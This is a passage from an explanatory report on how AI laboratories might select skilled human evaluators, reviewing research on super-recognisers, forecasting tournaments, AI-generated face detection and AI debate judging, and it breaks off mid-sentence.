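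The questionnaire predicted the second passport task about as well as the memory test did (a correlation of 0.41, ignoring the sign). The freelancers in Russell and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, were confident while guessing. Self-assessment is probably more useful for skills where people find out about their mistakes. People get feedback on faces all their lives, for example when they greet a stranger by mistake, but few learn whether a text they took for human writing came from a machine.

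Averaging helped more than selection. Balsdon and colleagues averaged the ratings of randomly drawn teams, with 1,000 draws for each team size. Unselected students had an average AUC of 0.873 alone and 0.941 in teams of three, which closes more than half the gap to a perfect score. Teams of three selected students reached 0.963. Selected and unselected teams gained similar amounts from averaging, so an employer who does both gets the benefits of each. The gains levelled off at eight people for both kinds of team.

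However, an employer pays for a screening test once, while three evaluators cost three times as much as one on every item. A laboratory collecting a million preference comparisons may therefore get better value from a small gain through selection, while a few hundred serious red-team verdicts may justify paying for a panel.

Balsdon and colleagues also looked for teams that do better than their members' skill predicts. Some teams did so in both weeks, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a measure of accuracy that ignores people's tendency to answer "match". They suggest that in these teams one member said "match" too often and another too rarely, so the average came out about right. Such a team is easier to arrange than one whose members notice different things, because a short test with known answers can show which way each person leans.

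### Why specialist teams look better

Working specialists often have a larger lead than Balsdon's selected students. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) tested four members of a London police unit. On the Glasgow test, the four averaged 95.8% and 194 police trainees averaged 81.3%, so the trainees' error rate was more than four times as high. On a harder test with photographs of male models, the four scored 90.3% and students 73.6%. On blurred pictures of celebrities and their lookalikes, the scores were 93% and 73%.

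A similar gap appeared at the Australian Passport Office. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave staff 18 seconds to check eight faces in a version of the passport task. Seven specialist examiners got 69% right. Twenty-four ordinary passport officers, who used face-recognition software every day, got 48% right, the same as untrained people. Years of service did not predict accuracy in either group of staff.

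The passport office chose its specialists without a formal test, so a test cannot explain their lead of about 20 percentage points. Some may have stayed in the job because they believed they were good at it. They also had more training than the ordinary officers, spent more of the day working with faces, and worked alongside other specialists who could correct them. Balsdon and colleagues suggest that motivation may also contribute, and that managers may pick people with a good record on past cases. A record built up over years contains far more evidence than an hour of testing. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes, and the size of the lead is uncertain because the groups had only four and seven people.

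The London unit discloses only that it selects people based on an interest in faces and an unnamed memory test. *Superior Face Recognisers* reports that a larger pool of London police specialists was about as accurate as super-recognisers from outside the police, which suggests that the specialists' advantage comes more from talent than from police work.

Pool size probably matters too. Balsdon and colleagues had only 114 students to choose from, and about one in six passed their cutoff, whereas a police force can pick the best few from thousands.

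### Natural talent and trained method

Super-recognisers and forensic examiners reach similar scores in different ways. In comparisons reported in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), super-recognisers were very accurate when they had two seconds to look at a pair of faces, while examiners did no better than students. Given 30 seconds, the examiners were more accurate than the students. Examiners seem to compare faces slowly, feature by feature, whereas super-recognisers see a match almost at once.

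The researchers then gave both groups a professional proficiency test of 20 pairs. The 16 examiners had an average AUC of 0.91 and the 37 super-recognisers 0.88, a difference that could be due to chance. Novices scored 0.76. The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours.

The two groups also made different kinds of mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident claims that two different people were the same person, which could send an innocent person to prison. The examiners made no such errors. They answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, often on the pairs that misled super-recognisers, who almost never gave that answer. A laboratory that compared the groups only by AUC would have judged them equal.

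Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found a similar contrast when they reanalysed the ratings from Phillips's study. Examiners most often answered +2 or −2, and super-recognisers +3 or −3. But in that study, the super-recognisers' extra confident errors came from mistaking one person for two, the opposite of the 2023 result. It seems fairly safe to expect super-recognisers to be overconfident, but not to predict which kind of confident error they will make more often.

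Hahn and colleagues also found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did (0.48 against 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Courts want examiners to agree, but averaging people's judgements helps more when their errors differ. This may be why the median AUC for Phillips's super-recognisers rose so quickly, from 0.83 for one person to 0.98 for two combined.

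In the 2023 comparison, averaging the judgments of two or three specialists, of either type or a mixture, was about as accurate as teams in real forensic laboratories, which had reached an AUC of 0.97. Teams that included both people and algorithms did best. Among pairs of photographs showing different people, those that humans found most alike tended to get the lowest similarity scores from the algorithms, so one could correct the other. Combining several algorithms helped less, probably because developers had trained them on similar photographs. An AI laboratory could likewise gain less from a second automated grader if it is built much like the first.

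### Selecting from a whole police force

Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, followed the selection of super-recognisers in the New South Wales Police Force in Australia from start to finish. Of about 17,000 staff invited, some 1,600 completed three online tests. The researchers' weak rule required an average score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the published norm, and 54 people met it. Their strict rule required a score that high on every test, and only 15 people met it. Thirty-eight people, 11 of whom had met the strict rule, came to the laboratory for further tests.

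On the new face-matching tests, the 38 officers scored 22% better than ordinary participants, and the 11 scored 28% better. These gains are much larger than those Balsdon and colleagues found, and the officers had no special training in between. So a test can select very good people when the pool is large and the passing score is high. The comparison favors the officers, though, because most of the ordinary participants were students, while the officers had volunteered twice and may have tried harder.

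When retested, 12 of the 38 fell below the original bar on both memory and matching, as one would expect if luck had helped some of them pass. All 11 from the strict group stayed well above average. Because a person is unlikely to be lucky on three separate tests, requiring a high score on each protects better against lucky passes than letting a very high score make up for a mediocre one. It also turns away some good people, which matters less to an employer with 1,600 candidates than to one with 20.

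The police super-recognisers were wrong 20% of the time on average when they compared selfies with passport photographs, and even the most accurate was wrong 8% of the time, according to UNSW's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks*.

A more recent test of people who had already qualified as super-recognisers found a smaller lead. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025), in *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures*, tested 32 of them on 200 new pairs of faces, each shown for 1.6 seconds. The super-recognisers got 82% right, compared with 75% for ordinary participants. Only 18 of the 32 scored at least one standard deviation above the ordinary average, and three did no better than average.

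In Berlin, Ramon and Vowels tested whether laboratory tests find the officers who do best on real police material. The force invited all of its nearly 18,000 officers, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five police tests that used authentic images from investigations. Sixty-eight qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests, and as a group they did better than the others on all five police tests. But some officers who had not qualified also did very well on several of the police tests, and an employer using only the laboratory tests would have overlooked them.

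This supports Balsdon's advice to test people on the actual task, with some reservations. Ramon helped develop the police tests. The officers took the laboratory tests first, when many were new to such tests, and may have tried harder on material that resembled their work. The 270 who finished are a tiny, self-selected part of the force.

For the wrong answers, the designers of the Berlin tests ran a face-recognition algorithm on the police images and used the faces of strangers that it mistook for the target. An officer who scores well therefore avoids the algorithm's mistakes. An AI laboratory could similarly build a screening test for evaluators from transcripts that its automated grader is known to have misjudged. The people who passed might not be the most accurate on ordinary transcripts, but they would be more likely to catch what the grader misses.

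## What do forecasting tournaments show about finding good judges?

Forecasting tournaments take much longer than face-matching tests, but they follow the same people for months or years, and the best-known one included randomised experiments. Irving and Askell got the idea of looking for superjudges from that tournament.

That tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock led it with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

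### How the project picked superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The project began with 2,246 volunteers from professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

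Active forecasters received $150 for the first year regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing best. A season lasted about nine months and had between 85 and 147 questions. At the end, the project invited the top 2% of each experimental group to become superforecasters. In the second year, 60 of them worked in five teams of 12.

### Scoring a forecast

The project used a Brier score that adds the squared error on each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, she scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, she scores 1.62. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.42 if she says so, but 0.60 if she exaggerates to 100%.

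Raw scores are a poor way to compare people who answered different questions. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such a deadly confrontation happens in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Skipping the question would have given a forecaster a better raw average than answering it sensibly.

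Researchers therefore compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question:

standardised score = (forecaster's score − average score on the question) ÷ standard deviation of scores on the question

Suppose the average score on a hard question is 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A forecaster who scores 1.30 gets a standardized score of −0.5, which is better than average because lower scores are better.

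Timing also affects scores, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. In the first year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last. For the leaderboards, the project filled in skipped questions and missed days with a typical score from the forecaster's group, so nobody could improve their rank by avoiding hard questions or starting late. A laboratory that sends its hardest transcripts to its best evaluators needs a similar correction, because otherwise their scores may be the lowest in the group.

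### What training, teamwork and selection added

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
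| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, superforecasters scored 0.19, where lower is better. That was about half the score of untrained people working alone and about a third less than that of trained teams. On a yes-or-no question, someone would score 0.19 by giving a 69% chance to what actually happened. The equivalent probabilities are 63% for trained teams and 56% for the untrained people.

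The project assigned people to the first four groups largely at random, so the differences between those groups are good evidence about training and teamwork. An online training module of about 45 minutes taught people to start from how often similar events occur, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. In the middle weeks, it improved the score of people working alone from 0.39 to 0.36. The true benefit is probably larger, because some people in the second year's "untrained" groups had received a different kind of training in the first year.

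Teamwork helped more, improving the score of untrained people from 0.39 to 0.32. Teams with training reached 0.28. Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning online, but each submitted a separate forecast. People who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

If superforecasters benefited from training and teamwork as much as other people did, these explain 0.11 of the 0.20 gap in the middle weeks between superforecasters and untrained people working alone, but only 0.06 of the 0.21 gap in the first week.

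We cannot attribute the rest of the superforecasters' advantage to selection alone, because the project did not assign people to the elite teams at random and changed several things for them at once. Superforecasters had a flattering title and very able teammates. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions rather than 61. To isolate the effect of selection, the project would have had to leave a random half of its top performers in their old groups.

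The fourth season gives a partial answer. By then the project was running prediction markets alongside its prediction polls. Poll participants state probabilities, while market participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared elite and ordinary crowds in both systems.

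In the markets, which had no teams, the elite crowd's Brier score was 20% better than the ordinary crowd's (0.173 against 0.215). In polls with teams, it was 23% better (0.156 against 0.203). The elite lead was about as large without teams, which suggests that most of it did not depend on having elite teammates. However, every elite forecaster had already taken part in at least one season, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new, so some of the lead may come from experience.

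### Did superforecasters regress to the mean?

Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that superforecasters regressed to the mean in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they did not regress two years in a row. Taken literally, that claim would mean luck played no part in getting them into the top 2%.

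The project's other data make that hard to believe. Atanasov and colleagues correlated people's ranks in one season with their ranks in the next. In polls, the correlation was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In markets, where they ranked people by earnings, the correlations for the same pairs of seasons were 0.25 and 0.18.

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.40 between seasons, the same forecasters should average only about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in the following season, around the 83rd percentile. With a correlation of 0.20, they should fall to around the 69th percentile.

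These correlations probably understate how stable skill was across the whole pool, because Atanasov and colleagues left out everyone who had reached elite status, and removing the best performers usually lowers a correlation. But the main explanation is probably that promotion changed the superforecasters' working conditions. They got better teammates and a reason to work harder, which may have roughly offset the decline expected as their luck ran out. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

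AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean.

Skill also seems less stable from one year to the next than within one record. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves and found that scores on the halves had a correlation of 0.74. Each half had roughly as many questions as a season, or fewer, so a shortage of questions does not explain why the correlation between seasons was much lower. A more likely reason is that people's effort, free time and interest change from year to year, although the two analyses also used different samples and measures. Even a long record may therefore go out of date, so a laboratory has to keep testing its evaluators.

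Market earnings are a noisier record than Brier scores because one large bet can decide whether a trader has a good or bad season. Yet selecting elite forecasters by their market earnings worked about as well as selecting them from the polls. In the third season, all the superforecasters worked in the same kind of team poll, and newly promoted traders were as accurate as people newly promoted from polls. There were only 21 such traders, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Returning superforecasters did better than both groups of newcomers, either because a year in an elite team had improved them or because they had proved themselves over a longer period.

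### Which signs of skill are worth using?

Tournaments are a slow and expensive way to find good forecasters, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to identify them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants. Accuracy was related to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

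Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 published correlations between such signs and accuracy, then tested many of the signs on 515 people who had worked alone in the project. For signs that came from the forecasts themselves, they used half of a person's questions to predict accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question could not inflate the result. In the table, a positive number means that the sign goes with better accuracy.

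| Sign of skill | Published correlations | Atanasov and Himmelstein's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.36 to 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Intelligence and numeracy tests | mostly 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 |
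| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0 to 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Education | 0.03 to 0.13 | about 0 |
| Citations of the person's research | 0 to 0.15 | not tested |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.09 | 0 |

Past accuracy is the best guide to who will judge well. The next best is how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's. This can be measured without knowing the outcome, but it could underrate an accurate person like Ines, who often disagrees with everyone else.

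People who updated their forecasts often and in small steps also did well, perhaps partly because they kept up with the news, which helps when a question stays open for three months. An evaluator usually makes each preference comparison only once, so a laboratory would have to look for other useful habits, such as opening a cited source before accepting a claim.

Intelligence test scores correlate moderately with forecasting accuracy (0.27) and explain about 7% of its variance. Two free tests, one of numeracy and one of the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer, predicted accuracy as well as a longer set that included commercial tests.

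Credentials were a much worse guide to who would judge well. Education had a near-zero correlation, but the project admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, so this shows only that an advanced degree made no difference among graduates. Fame may even be a bad sign, because in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, those whom governments, businesses and journalists consulted most often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

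That research also popularized the idea that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. Among the experts, foxes' probabilities matched events more closely. But a questionnaire meant to tell the two apart did not significantly predict accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that such questionnaires may become less useful once people know which answers look good.

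People who answered more questions tended to be less accurate (the correlation with worse scores was 0.25). This is a reason to be cautious about hiring by volume, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it kept its most prolific workers. However, superforecasters answered more questions than members of ordinary teams, so people who answer many questions can still be accurate.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also tested which signs improve predictions of skill when an employer already has the others, using a statistical method that drops predictors that contribute too little. Without data on past accuracy, the method gave most weight to closeness to the crowd, confident first forecasts and updating habits, and very little to intelligence. When data on past accuracy was added, the method dropped intelligence altogether. It never used education, political knowledge or self-rated expertise. An intelligence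 test is therefore most useful before an applicant has done any work.

### A test that takes an hour

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. The test includes carefully chosen forecasting questions about real events, as well as tasks on base rates (how common something is before one knows the details of a case) and Bayesian reasoning (changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives).

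This kind of reasoning matters for safety evaluation too. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a failure, and a filter flags 90% of the failures and 9% of the harmless transcripts. Only about 9% of the flagged transcripts contain a failure, because harmless ones are so much more common. Someone who ignores the base rate might assume nearly all of them do.

The test's developers found that the base-rate and Bayesian tasks predicted accuracy even after they controlled for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so an employer who hired only from the top quarter of scorers would have rejected the other third.

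The 75% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between test scores and accuracy. Even with a correlation that high, the standard deviation of accuracy among people with the same test score would be about half that of the whole group. The figure does not mean that the test identifies 75% of good forecasters, or that people who pass it are right 75% of the time.

It also doesn't show that an hour of testing can predict a year of work equally well. A correlation of 0.87 is higher than the 0.74 between two halves of the same person's record in the Good Judgment Project, and about twice the correlation between seasons. The test includes real forecasting questions, so it partly uses forecasting performance to predict forecasting performance.

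*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) shows how well the reasoning tasks predict forecasting accuracy without the forecasting questions. In data from a large project on assessing forecasting ability, 1,194 people took a set of cognitive tests and made 36 forecasts about things like economic figures. Test scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.67, so they explained about 45% of the variance.

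This is far more than the 7% that intelligence tests explained in the Good Judgment Project. Merkle and colleagues used a much larger set of tests, and their participants forecast numbers that change over time, which probably rewards numeracy. The participants also made their forecasts during a short survey, so those with low test scores could not compensate by updating diligently for months. The Good Judgment Project's graduates may also have differed less in ability, which would make any ability test explain less.

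### Shortening the test

The full set of tests took about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues calculated how informative each test was per minute, then picked a subset that took about 17 minutes. In an earlier sample of 170 people, average scores on the full set correlated at 0.70 with accuracy, compared with 0.61 for the subset.

They also designed an adaptive version, in which the next test depends on the person's results so far. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. After each test, a statistical model estimates the person's ability, and the next test is the remaining one expected to reveal the most about someone at that level.

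Merkle and colleagues tested this by replaying the recorded answers of 146 people. The procedure started with a test of denominator neglect, the mistake of preferring a lottery with 9 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10 because nine sounds like more. This test takes only a few minutes, but its scores alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. After about an hour of testing, further tests added very little.

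Choosing good tests mattered more than adapting their order to each person, because the procedure gave nearly everyone the tests in a similar order. A laboratory could get most of the benefit by giving everyone the same short list of tests.

The tests generally gave more information about people of below-average ability than about the best, so they are better for screening out weak applicants than for ranking strong ones. A laboratory could use a short reasoning test to narrow a large pool, then have the remaining applicants judge real transcripts.

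### A few good forecasters or many ordinary ones?

Among Balsdon's students, putting people into teams helped more than selecting them. Atanasov and colleagues found that selection still mattered a great deal when the elite and ordinary crowds were both large. In the fourth season, the elite crowds had 122 and 139 members, and the ordinary crowds had more than three times as many.

In the polls, a simple average of the elite forecasts scored 0.166 (lower is better). The ordinary crowd scored 0.203, even with an elaborate formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. When Atanasov and colleagues averaged the forecasts of just two elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, the result was still better than the whole ordinary crowd's weighted forecast.

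These results are compatible with Balsdon's finding that the gains from averaging students' judgments levelled off at eight people. Adding another 100 similar people to a crowd of 400 helps little, but adding better judges can still help.

The elite crowds did better because they were better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Calibration did not explain the difference, since an ordinary crowd's 70% forecasts came true about 70% of the time. Discrimination is worth paying for because it depends on clues that someone in the group has to notice, whereas an employer can correct a group's overconfidence afterwards with a formula.

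Finding these forecasters took thousands of volunteers, hundreds of questions and up to three seasons. Part of their lead may have come from following the news and updating their forecasts promptly. An evaluator who judges a finished transcript has no news to follow, so a laboratory that selected its evaluators just as strictly might gain less.

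## Does skill on one task carry over to another?

A laboratory tests evaluators on items with known answers and assumes that their skill will carry over to the items it needs them to judge. Those items may differ only slightly from the tested ones, as when evaluators tested on last month's transcripts judge this month's, or they may differ greatly, as when someone who is good at catching invented court cases starts checking chemistry. If some people were good judges of any subject, a laboratory could do much less testing.

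The argument for hiring such people has four premises:

1. Some people are lastingly better than others at the task on the test.
2. Their advantage comes from a general ability, such as careful reasoning, more than from clues that work only on that task.
3. On a new subject, this ability makes up for not knowing the subject.
4. The task changes slowly enough that last year's test result still holds.

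Some people are consistently better than others at face matching and forecasting, which supports the first step of the argument, at least for tasks like these. There is also good evidence for some general ability. For example, Merkle and colleagues' reasoning tests predicted forecasting accuracy well. However, how far such an ability extends is still in doubt.

### From real faces to AI-generated ones

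Super-recognisers are useful for checking whether skill carries over, because psychologists have measured their skill carefully. A closely related task is telling photographs of real people from AI-generated faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 ordinary viewers in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. The super-recognisers had all scored at least two standard deviations above average on three tests with real faces.

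In one experiment, people saw one face at a time and decided whether it was real. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN3, an image generator. In another, people saw a real face next to an AI face and tried to pick the AI one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some groups first took a five-minute lesson that pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and let them practise with feedback.

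| Group | AI faces caught, one face at a time | Correct choices between two faces |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 54% |
| Ordinary viewers, no lesson | about 30% | 42% |
| Super-recognisers after the lesson | 64% | 64% |
| Ordinary viewers after the lesson | 51% | 48% |

The middle column gives hit rates, which would be low for anyone who rarely calls a face fake, so they have to be read alongside false alarms. Untrained super-recognisers flagged real faces about as often as AI faces, so they did no better than guessing. Untrained ordinary viewers did worse. Their scores imply they flagged nearly half of the real faces but fewer than a third of the AI ones. Pooling their answers would not have helped. If three people are each right 42% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right only 38% of the time.

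The lesson raised the hit rate by 23 percentage points for super-recognisers and 20 for ordinary viewers, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterwards, super-recognisers were clearly above the level of guessing, while ordinary viewers had only reached it.

Some of the super-recognisers' skill did carry over. Without the lesson, they led ordinary viewers by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations when judging single faces. They had qualified as super-recognisers with a lead of at least two standard deviations, so the correlation between recognising real faces and spotting AI faces can't be much above 0.4. That is close to the correlation between the face memory test and Balsdon's passport task. At 0.4, people in the top tenth at recognising real faces would average around the 76th percentile at spotting AI faces. However, an employer who hired untrained super-recognisers for this job would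 have got the best people available, and their judgments would still have been no better than guesses.

Extra effort doesn't seem to explain the super-recognisers' lead. They spent longer on single faces than paid crowd workers did, but so did a group of unpaid volunteers with average face skills, who were no more accurate than the crowd workers.

Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, found a smaller advantage. Their 36 super-recognisers did 15% better than a typical sample, but only 7% better than 89 motivated controls who performed above the typical level. The lead over those controls was 0.55 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that participants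 were confident in their ability to spot AI faces even when their results did not justify it.

Dunn and colleagues also found a likely reason why the skill carries over at all. AI faces tend to be unusually average, with symmetrical features and typical proportions. The more average a face was, the more likely super-recognisers were to judge it as AI, but the controls showed no such pattern. Gray's result fits this explanation, because the lesson about odd teeth and hairlines helped super-recognisers at least as much as it helped other people. If super-recognisers had already been looking for those flaws, the lesson should have helped them less.

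So super-recognisers probably had a finer sense of what human faces look like, but no special knowledge of fakes. That sense doesn't help with every kind of fake. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with deepfake videos, in which super-recognisers were no more accurate than anyone else.

### The shelf life of a qualification

According to Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers did better than chance in an experiment by Dunn's team that used faces from StyleGAN2. Untrained super-recognisers did no better than chance on faces from its successor, StyleGAN3. Gray and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer generator. This isn't certain, because the two experiments used different people and pictures. But Dunn's team had removed images with obvious flaws, which should have made its test the harder of the two.

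The same thing can happen to someone who judges text, as it did when Annotator 3 performed much worse on articles by o1-Pro. In both cases, the person's eyesight or reading ability presumably stayed the same while the clues changed. Some researchers now date their findings for this reason. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes its results as a time-stamped snapshot of how well people detect portraits from models available in July 2025.

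Training can also go out of date. Learning to look for misplaced teeth helps only while image generators make that mistake. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) describes a lesson based instead on six overall qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable a face is. Everyone improved, and the best participants became almost perfect. A team in Canada repeated the experiment with new people and got similar gains.

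Five months earlier, the university had suggested that the skill was hard to train, because even super-recognisers had scored so modestly. An employer who rejected people based on those scores would have lost some who only needed better training. The new training may also become outdated, as the researchers tested it on StyleGAN faces and do not yet know whether it works on faces from other generators.

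### Superforecasters on questions about AI

Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that general ability can sometimes make up for missing knowledge in forecasting. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that in some domains the ordinary people in the Good Judgment Project forecast as well as experts, and perhaps better.

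In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

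Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. People chosen for their record on world politics did about as well as specialists on subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture, which is probably the best evidence that some people are good judges across subjects. But the result is less impressive because individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

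Superforecasters lagged on questions about AI. The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts, respectively.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
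| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. But if we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 1.64 for superforecasters and 1.17 for experts, both far worse than the 0.5 for always answering 50%.

The experts may have done better on the four AI questions because they expected technology to move faster, not because they knew more. They also expected more progress on climate technology than superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The four AI questions also can't count as four separate tests, since unexpectedly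 fast progress would make all of them come out the same way.

Later forecasts show the same ranking. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

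Specialists could be just as surprised. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

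Todd's review is informal, and other forecasts came out better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI judges that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the survey's forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. They were also too low on a test of computer use, by almost 13 points after a later correction raised the error from about 6.

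The superforecasters may have struggled because they tend to start from base rates. That works well for wars and elections, where most years resemble the one before, but it can mislead people about a technology that improves faster each year. A red-team evaluator with the same habit might dismiss a new kind of failure because no earlier model had produced it.

Accuracy on questions that resolve soon also gives little guidance about whom to trust on distant ones. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the most accurate short-term forecasters don't lean towards either side. It is still unknown whether forecasting skill carries over to such distant questions, because nobody can score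 the 2100 forecasts yet.

### Judging debates on different subjects

Irving and Askell hoped that skill at weighing arguments would carry over between subjects. A direct test would have the same people judge debates about several subjects and check whether the same ones do well each time. Three recent experiments on AI debates come close to this.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate in which two AI systems accused different suspects from a detective story. Accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so someone who picked the wrong culprit may have been given the hardest story. Neither confidence nor any kind of self-reported experience was associated with better judgments. People who knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those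 who didn't. That gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, so it would be rash to avoid mystery fans, but it gives no reason to seek them out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about ten scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised non-experts' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who felt very sure after the debate were more often right, which was not true of the readers of detective stories. Confidence may therefore be a useful sign of accuracy only on some subjects. But each person again judged only one debate, so we can't tell from the results who would do well across topics.

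In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged an average of 8.8 debates each, all on claims about COVID-19, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Repeated judgments can show who is consistently good on one subject, but not whether those people would be good on another.

An experiment that did cover several subjects would need care in its interpretation, because luck makes skills look less related than they are:

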